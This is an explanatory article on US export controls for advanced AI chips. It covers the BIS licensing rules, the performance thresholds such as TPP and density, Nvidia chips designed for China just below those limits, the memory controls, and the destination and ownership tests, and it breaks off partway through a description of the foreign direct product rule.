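# Export controls on advanced AI chips

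## What an AI chip export control is

An AI chip export control is a government rule that requires a company to get permission before sending certain high-performance processors, or servers that contain them, to certain countries, buyers or uses. The United States has had such rules for China since October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. They now cover every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. Since 19 November 2026, they have also covered data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules.

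### The chips and the firms that make them

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes the chips as those used to train and run AI models. The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it consists almost entirely of multiplying those numbers by other numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of instructions well, while an AI accelerator gives up some of that versatility in exchange for thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply in parallel.

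In training, the computer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction better. Engineers usually estimate that this takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make the prediction, and about twice as many operations to calculate the adjustments. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, peaks at nearly $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations a second and in practice might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take about 475 years on one chip and two and a half weeks on 10,000. The number of chips that a developer can connect in one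 place therefore matters as much as the speed of each.

Running a finished model ("inference") takes far less arithmetic per token but strains the chip's memory bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory to produce each token. At one byte per parameter, the same model takes up 100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so one chip can read the model 48 times a second and give a single user at most 48 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators serve many users with each pass because serving one at a time would be uneconomical. Reading memory at these speeds depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right next to the processor.

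Few firms can make such a chip, and none does every step itself. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the best-known accelerators on general sale but have no factories to make them. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the flagship chips of both Nvidia and AMD. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm then joins the memory and processor. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and a handful of American and Japanese toolmakers, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other factory equipment. A new leading-edge factory costs upwards of $20 billion, and getting working chips out of one also takes years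 of practice.

A supply chain this narrow has points where a government can restrict access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose its targets with that in mind. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) explains that the agency targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and that China does not make for itself. BIS has since extended its controls to other parts of the chain. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) set rules for companies that fabricate and package chips for others.

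A chip that TSMC makes for a customer can go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. BIS can still regulate it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export rules to some foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology or equipment.

### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the power to impose these controls. The act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The government can list controlled items and require licenses for them. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to give notice and take public comment before a rule takes effect. BIS has therefore issued most of the chip rules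 as "interim final rules", which bind companies before BIS invites comments. When companies complained about this, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.

The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. An exporter begins with the EAR's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for hardware, D for software, E for technology, meaning know-how). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the two numbers most relevant here, 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

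Export controls on AI chips combine a list-based control, which identifies the items covered, with a destination-based control, which sets the countries where those items need a license. A number on the list, such as 3A090, does not restrict exports by itself. A 3A090 chip needs a license for a buyer in Shanghai but generally not for a Canadian company in Toronto. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. It can require a license for a shipment that would otherwise not need one, provided the exporter knows the intended use. Under the EAR, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability of it. In October 2022, BIS used an end-use control for items going into Chinese supercomputers. The remote access rule of November 2026 is also an end-use control and applies to data centers in any country. BIS can also add a buyer to the Entity List, after which exports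 to that party need a license.

To get a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The EAR specifies in advance how BIS will review each class of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can show an unusually good reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless there is an unusually good reason to refuse it. Under case-by-case review, BIS commits to neither outcome. The review policy can determine whether a license requirement nearly bans exports or lets trade continue.

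In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved license applications to export the Nvidia H200 to users in China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a set of conditions. The chip stayed on the control list and still needs a license for China. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. The change covers only exports from the United States to those two destinations. Applications to send the chip to a Russian buyer, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, still face a presumption of denial.

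A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, one of several for advanced chips, in 2023. It covers less powerful data-center chips and some powerful chips, such as high-end gaming processors, that are not designed or marketed for data centers. The exporter must notify BIS before the first shipment to Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification, after which the exporter learns whether it may use the exception. The exception never covers shipments to military users or for military uses.

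### Why "sanctioned state" is the wrong term for China

Export controls are different from sanctions, though news reports often call the countries subject to them sanctioned states. Export controls apply to goods, software and know-how, while sanctions apply to a person, a company or a government. The Treasury Department administers most US sanctions. Under a full sanction, Americans may not deal with the target at all, and banks must freeze its assets. A Chinese company on the Entity List, which is an export control, cannot freely buy American technology, but the listing alone does not stop it from holding dollars or selling its products to Americans, as a full sanction would.

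China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The embargo on China dates from the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 countries in the group in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to all of them and to Macau. Most ordinary commerce between the US and China, which exchanged well over $500 billion of goods in 2024, falls outside both the embargo and the chip rules. BIS agreed with a commenter about "the importance of continued trade with China" and said it had preferred focused controls to a broad one on the whole country, even though they were more complex.

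Treasury rules bar Americans from almost all trade with Iran, with exceptions for such things as food and medicine, and nearly everything subject to the EAR needs a license for export to North Korea. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States blocked major Russian banks and companies and required licenses for a wide range of industrial goods, but it did not forbid all trade. In all three countries, these restrictions already made a lawful purchase of an Nvidia server very unlikely before the AI chip rules were added. For China, the AI chip rules were the main barrier to such a purchase, which is why nearly every dispute about them concerns China.

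The distinction between the two instruments is clearer in law than in how the US government uses them. BIS's announcement credited the November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

### The official aim, and how it grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first rules in a 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, which gave their aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The bureau's more specific concerns were China's military modernization, the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and China's supercomputers, which it argued in the rule's preamble help to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It cited AI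 as one of the things that such computers make possible.

The controls also had a broader, less prominent purpose from the start. At a public briefing six days after the rules came out, BIS linked them to a speech by the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, according to Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm. Sullivan's stated goal was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Because a lead is relative, this goal involves keeping a whole country's industry some years behind, which requires much wider controls than keeping chips out of a weapons laboratory.

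By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had widened its official rationale for the controls to include concern about chips that could train "frontier" models, the most capable of the day, because of those models' potential in warfare. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the updates would "significantly slow" China's development of next-generation frontier AI, on a call with reporters covered by Export Compliance Daily. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said the rules were meant to keep dangerous capabilities of future models from China and to preserve a relative American advantage for military and national security purposes. Her remarks were published in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. In January 2025 BIS extended the controls to models themselves with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Gibson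 Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the rule would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and for the parameters of some advanced models.

Officials continue to justify the controls on military grounds and deny any protectionist motive. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips that China can make itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that this may be true of some systems, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. BIS says the controls also cover civilian buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it much harder to tell who will use a chip only for civil ends. If that is right, the US cannot restrict military use without restricting the Chinese AI industry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU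 Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole series of controls as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes".

Which aim one has in mind changes what counts as failure. A few thousand smuggled chips could equip a weapons laboratory and would barely register in the total that a country needs to compete at the frontier. The aim of leadership is also elastic enough to support opposite policies: in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" as its reason for easing the review of H200 sales to China. Ten months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened access again and added cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list of dangers. (That document writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever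 earlier ones had "AI". An executive order changed the official term; the chips are the same.)

### The main steps

- October 2022: BIS creates 3A090 and 4A090 and requires a license for China, with a presumption of denial for most applications.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the definition of a controlled chip and extends the license requirement to all arms-embargoed countries, some others, and companies with headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau.
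- December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and puts 140 more entities on the Entity List, by Friedman and O'Casey's account.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule and, separately, the due diligence rule for chip fabricators and packagers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves the earlier chip controls in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
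- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS brings large-scale remote access under license, adds countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

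## Which chips are controlled

Entry 3A090 sets limits on quantities such as arithmetic speed and does not name chips, so an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip is covered. The limits apply equally to graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic and custom designs. The US government has twice changed which quantities count, each time after Nvidia had designed a chip for China around the existing limits.

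### The 2022 test and the A800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it met two thresholds. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its links to other chips, not counting links to memory, had to have a combined speed in both directions of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so a chip with slow links ought to be a poor choice for training, however fast it is on its own.

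Nvidia's A100, then its main data-center chip, scored 4,992 for processing and exactly 600 for its links. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, followed in 2023. Neither chip needed a license, and both did the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use as fast as the originals.

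The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. Engineers can arrange a training run so that chips keep calculating while data moves between them, and can divide a model so that less data has to cross the links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already dropped the link limit in its October 2023 rule, writing that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

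### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule replaced the limit on links with one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). (In one passage of the preamble BIS wrote that it had retained the link parameter. The new text of 3A090 has no such parameter; it survives only in 3A991, the entry for less sensitive chips.) BIS also rewrote the processing limit, because companies had complained that "operation" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The new measure is total processing performance:

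$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore calculate the score by multiplying the advertised operations per second by the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together.

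The bit length is there because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. By a raw count of operations it would be twice as powerful in the second case, but its TPP comes out the same:

$$989.5 \times 16 = 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

When the results differ between formats, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes that half of the numbers are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. BIS excludes this popular way of inflating the number and bases TPP on the figure without skipping.

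### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around by making smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design into five equal parts and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of about 3,170, well under 4,800, and a buyer could wire five of them together to get most of the original back. The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density to stop this:

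$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in mm}^2}$$

The area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional transistors found in every leading-edge chip. An H100 has an 814-square-millimeter die and a density of 19.4. If it were split into five equal chips, each would have a fifth of the TPP and a fifth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4.

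But the density limits only apply above a TPP of 1,600. A chip with one tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of 1,583, so they wouldn't apply to it. Connecting ten such chips to replace one H100 is expensive because of the extra boards, cables and electricity, which is presumably why BIS was willing to allow it.

### The 2023 test in full

Since November 2023 there have been two classes of controlled processor:

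- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100's density is 6.0, so both main limits in 3A090.a are a few percent below its scores. BIS seems to have based the limits on the A100.

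Chips in 3A090.b are weaker, but BIS judged that a developer with enough money could still train large systems on them. Exporters can ship the ones designed or marketed for data centers under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, after notifying BIS where the exception requires it. Mondaq called this category a "gray zone" because the notifications let BIS monitor sales and tighten the rules later.

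The rules treat gaming chips according to what the manufacturer designed and marketed them for. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers falls outside both classes if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or above, it falls under 3A090.a, but the license exception is available. Nvidia's top gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The RTX 4090 D's density is close to 8, which would put a data-center chip with the same specifications under 3A090.a. Buyers can still put gaming cards in servers, and BIS asked for comments on how to distinguish harmless chips from useful ones more precisely.

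A general-purpose computer, such as a server, or a circuit board falls under 4A090 if it contains even one 3A090 processor. BIS kept this rule because buyers could otherwise get the chip by buying the machine that contains it, though one commenter thought the rule too broad for a civilian product that happens to contain one such chip. Network security appliances and DNA sequencers are outside 4A090 because they are not general-purpose computers. Products with their own entries on the control list, such as certain encryption hardware, get a classification ending in ".z" and similar license requirements if they reach the same performance.

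The table applies the two tests to six Nvidia chips. The inputs are published specifications, except for the die areas of the H20 and B200, which are estimates. The H20 estimate assumes that Nvidia built it on the H100's die, as is generally believed.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
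|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | License | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | License | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Outside | Outside |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | 22.5 | 1,800 | 8.0 | License | 3A090.a |

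Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 test. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of $148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$, 1.3% below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins for chips of low density. The chip also has to stay under a density of 3.2, which at this TPP requires a die larger than $2{,}368 / 3.2 = 740$ square millimeters. Nvidia could have gotten the same performance from a much smaller and cheaper die, but the density would have been too high, so the test in effect gives designers a reason to use a large die and switch most of it off.

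Nvidia planned two smaller chips for China at the same time, and each fell just below one of the other thresholds. By their reported specifications, the L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, below the density threshold of 3.2. The L2 has a density above 5 but a TPP of about 1,540, below the TPP threshold of 1,600.

### What TPP leaves out

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but gave it faster memory and full-speed links to other chips, which the export-control test no longer counted. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the H20 also has more memory than the H100. As a result, the chip could not match Nvidia's flagships at training but was well suited to running finished models, according to Verdict (2025), which credits Bloomberg.

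A simple model shows how large the difference is. Take a language model with $P$ parameters, stored at one byte each, that is generating text for $B$ users at once. To produce one more token for every user, the chip reads all the parameters from memory once and does about two operations per parameter for each user. If it can read and calculate at the same time, the slower of the two jobs sets the time for the step:

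$$t = \max\left(\frac{P}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{2PB}{\text{operations per second}}\right)$$

When an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters for one user, it takes 21 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. It can produce at most 48 tokens a second, while the H20, which has faster memory, can produce 57.

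Arithmetic speed matters more as the number of users grows, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but calculates separately for each. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44, and its lead grows until about 295, when it produces nearly seven times as many tokens. So the H20 has an advantage only with small groups of users, at least in this model.

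Real services differ from the model in ways that mostly help the H20. The chip must reread each conversation's stored record for every new token, and users cannot share these records, so memory remains the bottleneck in long conversations even with many users. The H20 also has more room for these records, with 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. But a chip processes a user's prompt all at once, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read a long document, and the H20 is weak at arithmetic.

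Arithmetic speed limits training, as it does prompt processing, because the chip works on thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. A training run that takes two and a half weeks on 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in the same time, even if the H20s worked together with no loss of efficiency.

How much this gap in TPP matters depends on which use of the chips is the concern. TPP is roughly the right measure of how much a chip would help a Chinese developer train a frontier model, and by that measure the H20 is weak. But TPP badly understates the H20's usefulness for running existing models widely, for example for surveillance or cyberattacks. The distinction between training and running models has also blurred, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempted solutions and learn from the successful ones, and the H20 is good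 at generating those attempts.

### The controls on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until then, the hardware controls had targeted processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The new class, 3A090.c, covers HBM with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of the stack or its package. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold.

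The limit is far below the bandwidth per square millimeter of HBM and far above that of ordinary graphics memory. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, can deliver about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimeters, or nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A typical memory chip for a graphics card delivers about 0.4. BIS divided by area for the same reason as with processors. A limit on bandwidth alone would have let a chip maker avoid the controls by using more and smaller stacks at little extra cost.

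But 3A090.c only covers memory exported by itself. If HBM is packaged with a processor and the package's main function is processing, the processor's TPP and performance density determine the package's classification. On 31 December 2024, when companies had to start complying, they needed a license to export an H20's HBM stacks to China separately, but not as part of the H20.

Chinese designers of AI chips relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to slow their production. Its rule counts an HBM stack fixed to a simple control chip as memory, so exporters cannot avoid the control by adding such a chip. A separate license exception lets American and allied companies send less advanced HBM to packaging sites if they track what comes back. The rule sets no bandwidth limit for finished processors, although BIS wrote in it that a processor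 cannot reach its full capabilities without enough memory bandwidth.

The government applied such a criterion four months later, without amending 3A090. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for export to China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to Nvidia's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). Nvidia's wording includes no numerical thresholds and uses the H20 itself as the standard. Interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped as a criterion in 2023, was now a criterion again. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 was also restricted.

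### Products built just below the line

Nvidia's designs leave little doubt that companies respond to a published limit by making products just below it. A limit is partly meant to allow this. If BIS has chosen the right quantity to measure and the right level, it is content to see a chip 1% below the limit sold. When a commenter suggested relying more on companies' compliance programs, BIS remarked that these "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

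The controls work poorly when a designer can reduce the quantity they measure while keeping the performance that users need. The A800 lost link speed that training could mostly do without, and the H20 lost computing power that text generation often leaves idle. The addition of a lower class, 3A090.b, did not bring the H20 under control because that class also has a minimum threshold, and the H20 falls below it.

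A vaguer criterion, like the one in April 2025, is harder for chipmakers to design around, but it also makes planning harder. Nvidia built the H20 to meet the published rule, then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). If BIS had adopted a numerical limit on memory bandwidth alongside TPP in 2023, the rule would probably have been fairer to Nvidia and stricter on the H20.

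### A fixed threshold or a sliding one

Regulators had to update earlier computer controls as the technology improved. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised a license-exception limit for general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second. An ordinary phone now exceeds that many times over. Four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed how the agency measured computer performance, putting into effect an agreement by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

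The AI chip limits have been steadier. BIS restated the 2023 processor figures without change in December 2024, and the remote access rule of November 2026 uses the same classes, except 3A090.c, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Meanwhile, the best chips have moved further above the limits. The H100 had 3.3 times the TPP threshold for 3A090.a, and the B200 has 7.5 times.

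Over time, a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the frontier and catches more ordinary products. BIS foresaw this in 2023 and excluded gaming chips below 4,800, explaining that the limits would otherwise "increasingly control" chips not meant for data centers.

A sliding threshold would rise as the most advanced chips improve, keeping permitted chips a set distance behind them. To preserve the 2022 ratio between the threshold and the performance of the most advanced chips, BIS would have had to raise the threshold from 4,800 to about 10,900 when the B200 appeared. Supporters of a sliding threshold argue that a lead of a few years is enough for security, and that selling older chips earns American firms money for research and gives Chinese buyers less reason to switch to domestic suppliers. They also argue that a fixed limit eventually blocks sales of chips that China can make for itself,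 so American firms lose revenue while denying Chinese buyers very little.

The US government had followed a similar policy before. A commenter on the 2022 rule quoted National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, who had described that policy as a "sliding scale approach" meant to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that its rule was consistent with Sullivan's policy, but accepted that control parameters may need to be re-evaluated over time.

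The main objection to a sliding threshold is that computing power accumulates. Chips imported last year keep working alongside the better ones that the higher limit allows this year, and enough older chips can do the work of a new one, though they need more power and networking. A weapons simulation also remains just as dangerous when faster computers exist elsewhere. Developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation, so even a fixed limit permits more capable models each year, and a rising limit would add to that increase.

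Whether the limit should rise as American chips improve depends largely on whether the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability or a certain distance behind the United States. Only the second aim is a reason to raise it. The argument about domestic suppliers depends on what Chinese factories can produce, so it better supports a threshold tied to Chinese output than one tied to Nvidia's latest product. Neither way of adjusting the limit would have fixed the problem with the H20, because the limit measured arithmetic performance and the chip's strength was its memory.

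The Bureau of Industry and Security eased its review of H200 sales in January 2026 but did not change the limits in 3A090. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is still more than three times the 4,800 limit.

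## Which countries, companies and foreign-made chips are covered

An exporter of a 3A090 chip has to check the destination, where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered, the buyer's name and the intended use, because any one of these can bring the sale under the rules.

### Destination

The EAR places countries under arms embargoes in group D:5, those that raise national security concerns in D:1, and those that raise missile technology concerns in D:4. In October 2023 BIS required licenses for all three groups, 43 countries by Mondaq's count, because it believed that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners, are exempt. Israel, for example, is exempt because it is in A:6 as well as D:4.

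In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the four Asian countries had regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest. It attributes most of the demand to data centers that rented computing power to Chinese customers, and some of it to smuggling. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain this way. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a less favorable country group.

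Exporters don't need a license to ship to these five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report the shipments to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS therefore gets a running inventory of the chips that American companies install in the region, even though it does not approve each shipment.

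The table shows the rules as they have stood since 19 November 2026. It is based mainly on the review policies described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Destination | License for advanced AI chips | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Required | Case by case for some weaker chips, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran | Required | Presumption of denial |
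| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | Required | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for recipients that BIS has approved by name | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, such as Canada, Japan and Germany | Not required on the ground of destination | None |

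On paper, an application to export to Saudi Arabia, a D:4 country, starts from a better position than one for Singapore. For the five new countries, BIS will consider how well each government runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates with US enforcement. The case-by-case policy therefore also gives Washington bargaining power.

### Headquarters

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply chips to any entity that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has its ultimate parent there, even if the entity itself is in Germany or Japan. If licensing depended only on destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

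For about a year it was unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips into a new worldwide license requirement, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new parts of that rule. Some companies concluded that the headquarters test no longer applied either. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that BIS had never stopped enforcing the test, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The agency added that, "until further notice", genuine data-center operators did not have to switch off chips they already had.

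Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* described the guidance as a new restriction. It cited a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had been buying chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and believed this was legal. One unnamed source said the firms had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips, which is weak evidence for so large a number. If the purchases were anywhere near that large, the sellers either misread the rule or gambled that BIS would not apply it.

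In January 2026, the easier review of H200-class chips left out Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it is unclear whether it now covers them. A&O Shearman describes the case-by-case policy as covering shipments to China and Macau as well as companies headquartered there.

### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

For a company on the Entity List, the license requirement often covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary laptops and office software. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the list since May 2019.

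BIS has traditionally treated a listed company and its subsidiaries as legally separate, so an exporter could sell to an unlisted subsidiary if nothing suggested that the goods would go to the parent. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, would end this by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS modeled the test on the Treasury's sanctions test and that it adds stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. The rule would not automatically cover a firm in which a listed company holds 40%, even if that company appoints the whole board, because the test counts ownership and not control.

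If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, even when they come from the owner with the smaller stake. An exporter that knows a company has a listed shareholder but doesn't know the size of the stake must find out or apply for a license.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. At a summit in Busan on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule and put off considering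 the comments it had received. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions return when the suspension ends.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, listed or not. But that test leaves a gap where ownership is split. Suppose two listed Chinese firms own 30% and 20% of a data-center company in Canada, and Canadians own the rest. The company is headquartered in Canada and has no Chinese parent in the usual sense, so only the Affiliates Rule would clearly cover it.

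### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

All of these tests presuppose that the item is subject to the EAR. Anything shipped from the United States is, and so is anything of American origin wherever it happens to be. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may be neither, and BIS then relies on the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced computing works as follows:

1. The exporter classifies the chip. The rule applies if the chip falls under 3A090, or if it is in a computer that falls under 4A090, along with certain related items.
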